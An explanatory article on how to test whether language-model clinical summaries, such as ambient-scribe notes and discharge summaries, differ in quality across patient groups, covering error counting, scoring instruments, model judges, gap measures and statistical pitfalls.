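# Testing whether language models write clinical summaries of unequal quality for different demographic groups, and the data such tests need

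## How summaries written by language models could differ in quality between patient groups

A clinical summary is a short text that condenses a patient's records, or a single consultation, for a reader who doesn't have time for the full version. Clinicians used to write all of these summaries themselves, but hospitals and general practices now leave much of the first drafting to large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. The drafts could be worse for women than for men, for older patients than for younger ones, for one ethnic group than for another, or for people who do not share the clinician's first language.

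A demographic group is a set of patients who share a demographic characteristic. A group gap is the difference between two such groups in a quality score or an error rate. Measuring a gap usually involves two texts besides the model's summary. The source text is the record or transcript that the model summarises. A clinician writes the reference summary, and an evaluator scores the model's summary against it.

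### What the model does, and where hospitals use it

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to estimate which token (a word or a piece of a word) is likely to come next. To get a summary, the software gives the model the source text together with an instruction, for example to write one page for a ward doctor. The model then produces the summary token by token. If x stands for the source text and the instruction, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on for the tokens of the summary, the probability of a whole summary y is

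P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A fact from the record reaches the summary only if the model gives the words for it a high enough probability at some point, and no step in this procedure checks the summary against the record fact by fact. The model can therefore leave out something clinically relevant (an omission) or produce a statement that the source text does not support (a fabrication, which many papers call a hallucination). Every factor in the formula also depends on x, which includes the patient's sex, age and ethnicity where the record mentions them. These details can change the probability of any word in the summary, whether or not they are relevant to the illness.

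NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises buyers to ask whether a product's summaries are extractive, meaning that they copy passages from the transcript, or abstractive, meaning that they combine information into new text. Language models mostly write abstractive summaries. An extractive summary can omit a fact or take it out of context, but its sentences come from the source, whereas in an abstractive summary the model writes the sentences and chooses the adjectives.

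The most widespread product is the ambient scribe, software that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note with a language model. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimated from a national survey conducted between April and October 2025 that 73% of US hospitals used AI for this purpose. Because this is a share of hospitals rather than notes, a hospital with a handful of users counts as much as one with a scribe in every clinic. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) found that DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor made up more than 80% of installations among hospitals that use records software from Epic, the largest American supplier.

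British figures are less certain. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, found that 40% of 598 general practitioners were using a scribe in September and October 2025, while *Ambient AI in primary care* reports 14% of 1,003 in August 2025. Both surveys recruited doctors who had signed up with online companies. Derksen's sample was younger and more male than the profession, but reweighting it by sex and job role raised the estimate only to 43%, so those two factors do not explain the difference between the surveys.

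The other products mostly start from text that is already in the record. A chart summary condenses years of notes, letters and test results for a clinician who is new to the patient. In the survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed, 33% of hospitals used AI to summarise charts when one nurse hands over to another, and 26% when a patient arrives from another care setting. A discharge summary covers a single hospital stay: why the patient came in, what the staff did, which medicines changed and what still needs doing. Thirty-four per cent of hospitals used AI to generate these for patients. Plain-language versions, such as a letter or an instruction sheet, put the clinical text into everyday words for the patient, who will often have nothing to check them against.

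### From the consultation to the next clinician's decision

A gap in summary quality between patient groups can start in the patient's record, as this invented case shows. A 74-year-old woman speaks Cantonese at home and has basic English. She is prescribed apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots and makes bleeding more likely. She tells her family doctor that she has stopped taking it because her stools turned black, a possible sign of bleeding in the gut. Her daughter translates only part of this, and the doctor, who is running late, types "non-compliant with apixaban" without recording her reason.

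The source text is now worse than it would have been for a fluent English speaker, and a language model that summarises it cannot restore what is missing. The problem also exists without AI. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, a review of how health systems evaluate ambient scribes, cites research on ordinary clinician-written notes in which patients from minority backgrounds were more likely to be described in stigmatising terms. Ekstrom's question is whether AI amplifies such patterns, weakens them or shifts them elsewhere.

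When the woman returns in May, the practice has bought an ambient scribe. Speech recognition turns the recording into text, a second component works out who said what, and a language model writes the note from the result. She says that she did not go back to the tablets, but the transcript omits the "not". Derksen and colleagues mention clinicians' reports of scribes confusing "did" with "did not". Such errors may be more common for some patients than others. NHS England warns that scribes may have varying success with some accents and regional dialects, people who speak English as a second language, and speech disorders.

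Ekstrom cites an analysis of five major commercial speech recognisers that found substantial racial disparities in word error rates, but rightly cautions that this is evidence about one component, not about finished notes. A language model might repair a garbled word from context, or it might write a confident sentence based on the error. The woman's visit is also difficult because three people are talking, and software that has to separate a patient from a relative who is interpreting can credit one with the other's words. The scribe users in *Ambient AI in primary care* reported errors most often in consultations with several speakers, in complex histories and in non-English encounters. The woman's visit would fit all three descriptions, though these reports are doctors' impressions, not counts from an audit.

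In August she falls at home and goes to hospital, where a language model summarises her record for the admitting doctor. Suppose the record is accurate by then, because a locum in June noted the black stools and corrected the other errors. The model could still treat that content differently from the same content in another patient's record. The input x includes the words "Cantonese-speaking, daughter interprets", and in the model's training text, similar words may have appeared alongside remarks about patients not taking their medicines. The model might therefore write "stopped apixaban after black stools" for an English speaker but "poor adherence to apixaban" for her. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which covers bias in clinical language models more generally, describes the same mechanism, in which a model given demographic context may add assumptions about adherence, lifestyle, pain perception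 or socioeconomic status, even when its final answer stays the same.

The admitting doctor has to decide whether to restart the apixaban. If she read about the black stools, she would look for a bleed before prescribing anything. If she read "poor adherence" instead, she might well explain to the patient why the tablets are important and restart them.

NHS England requires users to review and approve a scribe's output before anyone acts on it, but this review may not catch every error. A doctor who was in the room has a fair chance of spotting a false sentence. An omission is harder to spot because it leaves nothing on the page to check, and the admitting doctor in August was not in the room. Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine has produced. Ekstrom cites an experiment on prescribing software in which clinicians abandoned their own correct judgment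 in about 5% of cases after the computer gave wrong advice, though nobody yet knows how far this applies to reading a drafted note. Once a clinician signs the note, any error left in it, including one that began in speech recognition, enters the record, and the next model receives it as source text.

This chain of effects is hypothetical. Ekstrom calls unequal documentation by scribes plausible and measurable, but does not claim that anyone has established it. The review examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of scribes in real use, and none broke down its results by the patient's language or demographic group. Ekstrom chose the six as illustrations, so they do not represent the whole field, but they include a deployment of about 2.5 million consultations.

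### Unequal accuracy, unequal wording and unequal care

Summaries can differ in accuracy, with more omissions or fabrications for one group than for another. They can also differ in wording even when all the facts are present and correct. For example, one summary might say that a woman "has stopped her tablets" and another that she is "non-compliant", and both would be strictly true. Either kind of difference may lead to unequal care, depending on what the next clinician does. A missing detail about an old ankle sprain, for instance, will probably not change anyone's treatment.

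Researchers on fairness in machine learning distinguish allocational from representational harms, using terms that largely go back to work by Barocas and colleagues in 2017. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) defines an allocational harm as members of a social group unfairly losing access to important resources or opportunities. It defines a representational harm as a system's output affecting how people understand and regard a group, and thereby the group's standing. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines representational harm in a way that better fits a single patient, as a negative, stereotypical, denigrating or unfair description of someone on the basis of identity. Under these definitions, unequal wording in a summary is a representational harm, while unequal care is an allocational harm.

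*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* also argues that language systems are less prone to allocational harm, because organisations do not typically use them to hand out resources. That argument is weaker for clinical summaries, because the people who read them allocate tests, drugs and beds, sometimes within minutes and with little other information. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* notes that representational harms often contribute to allocational ones. For example, the phrase "poor adherence" in an admission summary can directly affect the care a patient receives.

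Unequal accuracy does not fit well under allocative or representational harm, and writers have classified it in different ways. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, has a separate category for quality-of-service harms, which roughly means that a system works less well for some people than for others. *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* (Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues, 2025) sorted 38 studies into allocative harm, representational harm and "performance disparities", a category for whatever did not fit the other two. Few studies fell into that last category, but the review had excluded any study that looked only at accuracy, so the small number is weak evidence of how common such disparities are.

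*Characteristics of Harmful Text* proposes the term "capability fairness" for performance that is equal across groups "or justifiably different". The exception for justified differences will be hard to apply in any audit of summaries. Older patients tend to have longer records, which are harder to condense, so even an unprejudiced model may well omit more about them. That difference could be called justified because the model is not reacting to age, but older patients would still get less complete summaries, and a hospital that wants to know which patients its software serves badly would still want to measure the difference.

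Most tests measure the accuracy and wording of summaries rather than their effect on care, because scoring a text is far easier than tracing what a doctor did after reading it. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* notes that real-world disparities resulting from generated text are rarely benchmarked, and that differences in performance can serve as a proxy because they might be expected to lead to harm. That expectation is reasonable, but a test that examines only the summaries does not confirm it.

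### Two basic designs

A counterfactual test takes one source text, changes only the patient's demographic details (such as "she" to "he", or "Cantonese-speaking" to "English-speaking"), has the model summarise both versions and compares the results. It rests on the principle, stated in *Beyond Accuracy*, that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. Researchers have run such a test on care records from London, changing the patient's gender. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, a difference that persists over many records and repeated runs must come from how the model treats the same content. For the same reason, the test cannot detect a poorer source text, and it cannot detect worse speech recognition unless the testers vary the voice on a recording. An observational comparison instead compares the quality of summaries for real patients from different groups. It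 can detect gaps that come from the source text, the speech recognition or the model, but it cannot separate them from one another or from case mix, the differences in illness, record length and type of visit that make some records harder to summarise than others. The result also depends on what evaluators check the summaries against. If they score each summary against the record, one that faithfully repeats "non-compliant with apixaban" scores well even if the record is wrong. If they score a scribe's note against the transcript, they miss the lost "not", which only the recording would reveal. For scribes, Ekstrom proposes auditing in stages, first word error rates by language, accent and dialect group, then errors about who was speaking, then omissions from the note. An observational comparison also requires evaluators to know which group each patient belongs to, and most collections of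 clinical text lack demographic fields, the structured entries for details like ethnicity or preferred language.

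## Scoring the quality of a single summary

Each summary needs a score before groups can be compared. An evaluator can count the facts that a summary gets right and wrong, measure how closely it matches a clinician's version, or ask doctors or another language model to rate it. These methods can give the same summary very different scores, and some scores barely change when a summary leaves something out.

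### Counting facts

The most direct method is to list the facts that matter and check each one. Take the 74-year-old woman from the invented case, and suppose that a clinician reads her record and lists 20 facts that the admitting doctor needs. The model's summary includes 16 of them. It also states that she takes ibuprofen, which appears nowhere in the record. If each fact takes up one statement, the summary contains 17 statements, and the two error rates are

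omission rate = (20 − 16) / 20 = 20%

share of unsupported statements = 1 / 17 ≈ 6%

An evaluator needs to measure both fabrications and omissions, because a model can improve on one while making the other worse. For example, a three-sentence summary that included only well-supported facts would contain no fabrications but would leave out nearly everything in the source.

Neither figure depends on which facts are missing. The four omissions might be an ankle sprain and some old vaccinations, or they might include the black stools. Evaluators can account for this by giving important facts more weight. If five of the 20 facts are critical and count three times as much as the rest, the total weight is 5 × 3 + 15 = 30. Omitting four minor facts then gives a weighted omission rate of 4/30, or 13%, while omitting four critical ones gives 12/30, or 40%.

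Someone has to decide which facts are critical, and opinions differ. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two language models graded the importance of the same clinical details. Their Cohen's kappa was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 with a written rubric, but that comparison also used different models and different details, so the rubric may not explain all of the increase.

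Doctors also disagree about which omissions matter. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches for omissions in summaries of hospital stays. Two doctors reviewed 250 sentences that the tool had flagged as missing from summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one doctor considered the omission clinically meaningful in 141 cases, but both did in only 71.

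### Matching a clinician's version

Listing facts is slow, so researchers often use software to compare the model's summary with a reference summary. *AgenticSum* (2026) uses three common measures. BLEU counts the words and short phrases the two texts share. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words in their context, so a synonym can count as a partial match.

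Suppose the reference summary is "She stopped apixaban because of black stools". The sentence "She restarted apixaban because of black stools" contains six of its seven words in the right order, so its ROUGE-L recall is 86%, although it means the opposite. "Patient discontinued anticoagulant after melaena" is correct (melaena means black, tarry stools) but scores zero. One-word reversals also occur in real summaries. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4 reported a negative HINTS exam, an eye-movement check that helps doctors distinguish a stroke from an inner-ear problem, as positive. BERTScore handles synonyms better, but it can also miss a reversal because words with opposite meanings tend to occur in similar contexts.

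Training a model to imitate clinicians can also make it more fluent but less accurate. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) trained a small Llama model on clinician-written references, and the model's summaries read better but contained nearly twice as many fabrications.

The reference may also be wrong. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript. Notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other. For an audit of gaps between groups, the greater danger is that references are worse for some patients than for others, because a summary that omits the same facts as its reference still scores well.

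OmitEHR could have a similar problem. It does not need a reference for each new summary, but it learned which sentences matter from doctors' summaries of past hospital stays. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that those summaries may not capture everything important. If the doctors routinely left out some patients' pain, the tool could learn to treat such pain as unimportant.

### Ratings by clinicians

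Clinicians can also rate the whole text on a scale. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents the PDSQI-9, a nine-item scale for summaries that language models write from several notes. It is based on the PDQI-9, an older scale for notes written by doctors. A panel of nine, including physicians, software developers and data scientists, revised the older scale in three rounds. They dropped the items on whether a note is up to date and whether it is consistent, and added one on citations and one on stigmatising language.

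The table lists the items with their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters. Like kappa, alpha is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

| Item | What the rater judges | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Statements carry appropriate citations to the source notes | 0.77 |
| Accurate | The summary is free of incorrect information | 0.39 |
| Thorough | It covers all pertinent patient issues | 0.42 |
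| Useful | The content is relevant and valuable | 0.35 |
| Organized | The structure makes the clinical course clear | 0.40 |
| Comprehensible | The text is clear and unambiguous | 0.15 |
| Succinct | It is brief, without redundancy | 0.66 |
| Synthesized | It reflects an understanding of the patient's status and supports a care plan | 0.31 |
| Stigmatizing | It is free of stigmatising language (yes or no) | Not calculated; raters were unanimous on 87% of summaries |

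To validate the scale, the developers had three language models summarise the notes of 200 patients. They told the models to make mistakes in some summaries so that the scores would cover the whole range. Seven physicians then produced 779 ratings of the 200 summaries. The scale clearly separated the best summaries from the worst. The developers reported high reliability, with an intraclass correlation of 0.867, but the overall alpha was only 0.575.

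The intraclass correlation is higher than alpha mainly because here it describes the average score of several raters. For five raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of one rater's score as 0.867 / (5 − 4 × 0.867) ≈ 0.57, almost the same as alpha. A hospital that uses only one rater per summary should expect the lower figure. Even that may be optimistic, because raters agree more easily when some of the texts are deliberately bad.

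Raters also agreed much less on accuracy and thoroughness, the items closest to measuring fabrications and omissions, than on citations and brevity. As the source notes got longer, thoroughness scores fell (a correlation of −0.31) and raters disagreed more about them. An audit that relied on this item would therefore tend to give lower and less certain scores to summaries for older patients with long records.

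The older PDQI-9 is still used, for example to rate scribe notes from simulated visits. But *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 220 emergency notes in which two sets of PDQI-9 ratings had a correlation of just 0.07.

Some of this disagreement comes from raters who are stricter than others. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, asked 21 emergency physicians to compare one-sentence summaries by GPT-4o with ones by doctors, without saying which was which. GPT-4o scored 0.4 to 0.8 points higher on a five-point scale. The physicians' strictness varied by about as much, with a standard deviation of 0.65 to 0.80 points. This had little effect on the comparison because each physician rated both summaries of the same patient. In an observational comparison, every summary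 belongs to a different patient, so the auditor has to spread each rater's work across the groups. Otherwise, a strict doctor who reviewed mostly Cantonese speakers would make their summaries look worse even if they were equally good.

Rating summaries by hand is also slow. The junior physicians in the PDSQI-9 study took a median of 11 minutes per summary, so rating 1,000 summaries once would take about 180 hours.

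### How often summaries contain errors

The 2025 study by Williams and colleagues provides a historical baseline. They had GPT-4 summarise the doctor's notes from 100 emergency visits to a San Francisco hospital. Two emergency medicine residents checked every summary against the note and found fabrications in 42% of the summaries, omissions in 47%, and no errors in 33%. Most errors were minor, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7.

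Some of the fabrications occurred only because the hospital had redacted parts of the notes to protect patients' privacy, and GPT-4 filled in the blanks. These made up 15 of the 48 fabrications that the researchers categorised. In the most dangerous case, GPT-4 attributed a patient's vertigo to a stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. Williams and colleagues published no error rates by patient group, and with only 18 Black patients in the sample, such rates would have been very imprecise.

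Newer models seem to fabricate less, but they still leave things out. A table in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* reports that Grolleau and colleagues (2026) found fabrications in 2 of 100 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro and omissions in 25. Their study was a 10-week pilot with 11 hospital doctors at Stanford, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that blinded clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries and rated the AI versions about as correct as the doctors' but less complete.

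However, the doctors who worked with Lin and colleagues both confirmed at least one omission in 24 of 25 summaries, which were also written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software around the model was different, which may explain part of the contrast with Grolleau's 25%. But the doctors also had far more help finding omissions. They received ten candidate omissions per summary, each with a short computer-written explanation, and there were no decoys to test how readily they would confirm a candidate.

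Fox and colleagues measured how much error rates depend on the method of counting. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, producing 565 notes. One language model proposed possible errors, and two others tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. When the researchers replaced the reviewing models' strict instruction with a lenient one on a sample of the notes, the share of proposed errors they confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Comparing one study's error rate for women with another study's rate for men therefore makes little sense.

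The error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per sentence or per summary. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors found fabrications in just 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes, which sounds far better than 31% or 42% of summaries. But the 450 notes contained 12,999 sentences, or about 29 per note. If the errors fell at random, 1 − 0.9853²⁹ ≈ 35% of the notes would contain at least one. A longer summary has more chances to contain an error, so a per-summary rate will tend to make the model look worse for patients with complicated histories. An audit should also report errors per fact or per statement.

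In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected doctors' comments on 147 chart summaries by an early version of GPT-4. The doctors reported missing information 46 times and fabricated or erroneous information five times. One summary omitted a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe premenstrual condition, although her medication for it had changed. The doctor wondered whether the model was biased against considering women's symptoms. The suspicion is reasonable, but one case cannot settle it unless we also know how often the model omits comparable conditions in men. A difference in quality between groups could consist entirely of such omissions, so a test needs a scoring method that can detect them.

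### Model judges and missing facts

Because clinicians' time is expensive, developers increasingly use a model judge, a language model that reads the source text and the summary and reports problems. Fox and colleagues tested such judges on 500 pairs of consultation notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one planted error. The researchers removed a fact from 298 copies and added or altered one in the other 202. A judge got a pair right if it rated the faulty copy lower, and a tie counted as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

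In practice a judge has only one note, with no clean copy to compare it to. Among versions of the judge with a tolerable false-alarm rate, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judge probably misses omissions because they leave it no text to examine. Prompting it to look for missing information, or running it eight times and combining the answers, did not make it usable.

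Going back to counting facts helped. When a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, it flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean notes. Another version flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the clean ones. Both still missed most omissions, especially when the fact missing from one section appeared under another heading.

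Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest because they sell evaluation tools, but their own product's judge was among those that did badly. Most of the tests used one family of judge models with step-by-step reasoning turned off. A judge from Google's Gemini family flagged about 20% of the notes that had omissions, at a low false-alarm rate, but it too was much better at spotting additions and alterations than omissions.

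A weak judge can make a large group gap almost disappear. Let d be the share of summaries with an omission that the judge flags, and f the share of clean summaries that it flags by mistake. If a share p of a group's summaries have an omission, the judge flags

d × p + f × (1 − p)

of them. When d and f are the same for both groups, subtracting one group's result from the other's gives

measured gap = (d − f) × true gap

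Suppose that 30% of summaries for English speakers and 50% of those for Cantonese speakers lack an important fact. With d = 8.3% and f = 6.5%, the measured gap would be 0.018 × 20, or about 0.4 points, instead of the true 20. The hospital would see error rates of 7.0% and 7.4% and probably conclude that its software treats both groups equally. The best of the fact-checking versions would show a gap of about 6 points. An auditor who knew d and f could divide the measured gap by (d − f) to recover the true gap, but dividing by 0.018 would also multiply the random error by more than 50.

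### Word lists for judgemental language

Researchers often assess wording by counting how many words from a fixed list occur in a text. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, using a list of 251 potentially stigmatising terms. At the University of California, Irvine, they compared 66,297 sections of notes drafted by two commercial scribes with the same sections after clinicians had edited them. At least one listed term occurred in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions, so the clinicians' edits appeared to make the notes more judgemental.

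These percentages may not reliably measure judgemental language, because some of the most common terms have neutral clinical uses. "Control" made up 6,935 of the 19,877 mentions in the drafts, or 35%, and in clinical writing it often describes a disease. For example, an AI-written summary in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gives "worsening control" as the reason for increasing a patient's diabetes medication. The reason turned out to be false, but the phrase doesn't insult the patient. "Failure", the fourth most common term, occurs in "heart failure" and "kidney failure". The list also includes "non-alcoholic", as in non-alcoholic fatty liver disease. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts individual terms without capturing context. The 21.4% probably overstates how many drafts contain judgemental language, though the count also misses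 judgemental sentences that use none of the 251 terms.

About three quarters of the net increase in mentions after editing came from two words. "States" rose from 360 to 1,674, and "apparently" from fewer than 40 to 1,148. "Control" became less common, so it does not explain the increase. A doctor who writes that a patient "apparently" took her tablets may be expressing disbelief. "Patient states that" can also express disbelief, but doctors often write it out of habit, and only someone who reads the sentences can tell which is meant.

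Zhou and colleagues did not analyse their results by ethnicity, age, sex or insurance, so the study cannot show a gap between groups. If an auditor used the same list to compare groups, summaries for the group with more diabetes would probably mention "control" more often, however respectful they were. To correct for this, clinicians could read a sample of the flagged sentences from each group and work out what share is actually judgemental.

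### Checking the instrument for bias

A scoring instrument can also be biased. Before an audit, the auditor should check that it gives equal scores to texts that differ only in the patient's group. In this counterfactual test, the auditor scores each summary alongside a copy with different demographic details. The source text and any reference summary need the same change. Otherwise a word-overlap score will fall because "he" no longer matches "she", and a model judge may report the mismatch as an error.

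The average difference between the copies should be close to zero, and the uncertainty around it should be smaller than the smallest gap the audit needs to detect. A model judge has to score each copy several times because its answers vary. The judges in the experiment by Fox and colleagues gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time. Human raters would notice if they saw both copies, so each should see only one, chosen at random. At least one sentiment scorer, a program that rates how positive a text is, has failed this check.

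The auditor should also plant the same error in both copies and compare how often the instrument finds it, because a judge might treat clean summaries equally but notice a missing mention of chest pain more often when the patient is a man. In the formula for the measured gap, the clean copies show whether f is the same for both groups, and the planted errors show whether d is. Even small differences matter. Suppose that 30% of summaries in both groups have an omission, but the judge wrongly flags 6.5% of clean summaries in one group and 10% in the other. It would report a gap of 0.7 × 3.5, or about 2.5 points, when the real gap is zero. That is several times the 0.4 points that the weak judge would report for a real gap of 20 points.

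A word list will almost always pass a check that changes only the patient's gender, because it counts "control" once whether the patient is "he" or "she". It can still produce a false gap between groups when one has more diabetes, since "control" is common in notes about diabetes. An instrument that passes this check may therefore be unsuitable for other reasons.

### Simulated patients as raters

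Some summaries are written for patients, and doctors are poorly placed to judge whether someone without medical training will understand them. In *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could stand in for these readers. They recruited 99 people online. Each person read three of four discharge summaries and answered eight questions about the content of each, such as the diagnosis and the medicines, and two about how clear it was. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered the same questions in the role of patients with a stated age, gender, ethnicity and level of education.

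The models came closer to the human answers on content than on clarity. On content, all four matched the most common answers of people with a college degree better than those of people without one. Such a bias would disqualify a model as a scoring instrument, but the evidence for it is weak. The average difference was only about 0.1, on a scale where the largest possible distance is about 2.9. Readers without a degree also agreed less with one another, by almost the same amount, which would make their answers harder for any model to match. When Ma and colleagues compared the full spread of answers instead of the most common one, two of the four models were closer to the group without a degree.

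The differences were larger for clarity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was off by 1.63 for less educated readers and 0.75 for more educated ones, although these figures come from just two questions about four texts. GPT-5.2 was slightly further off for more educated readers.

All the models chose "I don't know" and "Not provided" less often than people did, which is a more serious problem for an audit. A hospital that relied on simulated patients could approve a letter that many real patients would find confusing. The study also had only one participant aged 65 or over and three Asian participants, so it cannot show how well the models imitate older or Asian patients.

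## Turning scores into a comparison between groups

The size of a gap between groups depends on the measure the auditor chooses, and in a small sample the gap may reflect chance more than the model's behavior.

### Measures of the gap

If a group g has n summaries with scores s₁, s₂, … sₙ, its mean score is

M_g = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

and the difference in mean score between groups A and B is M_A − M_B. When evaluators only record whether a summary contains an error, the auditor can use the difference in error rate, p_A − p_B, where p_g is the share of group g's summaries that contain one.

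Two groups can have the same mean score but different error rates. If one group's four summaries are all rated 4 out of 5 and another's are rated 5, 5, 5 and 1, both means are 4, but the summary rated 1 may be the one that harms someone. If any rating below 3 counts as an error, the groups' error rates are 0% and 25%.

With more than two groups, researchers often report the distance between the best and worst:

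ΔM = highest M_g − lowest M_g

This gap is zero when a model serves every group equally badly. To guard against that, the auditor can also report the score of the worst-off group, which is the lowest M_g, or use a measure that combines the gap with overall quality. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, used a combined measure for models that write reports on chest X-rays. Their equity-scaled metric divides the overall score by one plus the gap:

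ES = M_all / (1 + ΔM)

FairLLaVA is a training method meant to stop such models from relying on signs of a patient's age, sex or race. The table compares a model trained this way with Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, across racial groups. It gives GREEN scores as percentages, and higher is better. The score reflects how many clinically significant errors a language model finds in a report.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | FairLLaVA |
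|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 16.1 | 34.3 |
| Gap between best and worst racial group | 1.9 | 10.0 |
| Equity-scaled score | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Score of the worst-off group (range implied by the first two rows) | 14.2 to 16.1 | 24.3 to 34.3 |

FairLLaVA wrote better reports than Qwen for every racial group, even though its gap between groups was about five times as large. Qwen's gap is small only because its reports are poor for everyone. The overall score has to lie between the best and worst groups' scores, so with an overall score of 16.1 and a gap of 1.9, Qwen's best group scored at most 18.0, while FairLLaVA's worst group scored at least 24.3.

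The equity-scaled metric should have detected this, but it still ranks Qwen above FairLLaVA. Bhosale and colleagues call such results an artifact of the trade-off between gaps and overall quality. The ranking also depends on the units. With scores in percentages, a gap of 10 points divides FairLLaVA's score by 11. If we write the same scores as fractions of 1, the formula gives 0.16 for Qwen and 0.31 for FairLLaVA, and the ranking reverses. A hospital shouldn't choose software using a measure whose rankings can change with the units. It is safer to ask for every group's score and calculate the other measures from those.

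FairLLaVA's 10-point gap is still a concern, and it is larger than the 8.0-point gap of LLaVA-Rad, an X-ray model without the fairness training. But when the researchers compared racial groups among patients of the same sex and age group, FairLLaVA had the smaller gap (4.8 points against 6.3), so differences in case mix can change which model looks fairer.

### Confidence intervals

An audit covers only a sample of summaries, and another sample would give a somewhat different gap. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many audits, 95% of such ranges would contain the true gap. For a difference in error rate, the auditor first calculates the standard error, which measures how much the gap varies from sample to sample:

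SE = √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

95% interval = (p_A − p_B) ± 1.96 × SE

Suppose 100 summaries for English speakers had an omission rate of 47%, the rate for GPT-4 in the study by Williams and colleagues, and 100 summaries for Cantonese speakers had a rate of 52%. The 5-point difference would have a standard error of 7.1 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +19 points. The model could therefore be much worse for Cantonese speakers or somewhat better.

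When a score has no convenient formula for its confidence interval, researchers use the bootstrap. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the audited summaries, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap between groups. It does this about a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The measured gap between the best and worst groups tends to overstate the true gap, because choosing the highest and lowest scores also selects for sampling error. If five groups had identical true scores, and each group's mean had a standard error of 2 points, the measured gap would still average about 4.7 points. Bhosale and colleagues found that their gaps and equity-scaled scores varied widely across bootstrap resamples. Their test data included only 51 cases from Hispanic patients and 77 from Asian patients.

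All of this assumes that the summaries are independent, which they are not if several belong to the same patient. A patient with a confusing record will probably get several bad summaries. *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* gives a correction for a similar problem in trials of group therapy. Applied to summaries, it becomes

effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where N is the number of summaries, m is the number per patient and ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient. Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, tested language models that extract symptoms from clinical notes. One of their test sets had 105 notes from six surgical patients, or 17.5 per patient. If ρ were 0.3, those 105 notes would be worth about 18 independent ones. The researchers' bootstrap drew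 individual notes instead of whole patients, and they acknowledge that this may have made their intervals too narrow.

### Many comparisons and intersecting groups

Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the true gap were zero. Each extra comparison therefore adds another chance of a false alarm. With 12 independent comparisons and no real gaps, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, so each of the 12 needs a p-value below about 0.004. This also makes real gaps harder to detect, so an auditor who tests dozens of groups this way may miss real gaps and clear the software. It is better to choose a few important comparisons in advance.

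Intersecting groups make the problem worse. A model might write good summaries for women and for Black patients on average, but poor ones for older Black women. To detect this, the auditor has to score enough of these women's summaries. If 10% of the patients in a 2,000-patient audit are Black, half of those are women and a quarter of those women are over 75, the audit has 25 older Black women. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) show in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* how quickly such groups multiply. Three yes-or-no characteristics, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities produce 2,592 groups, even without including age.

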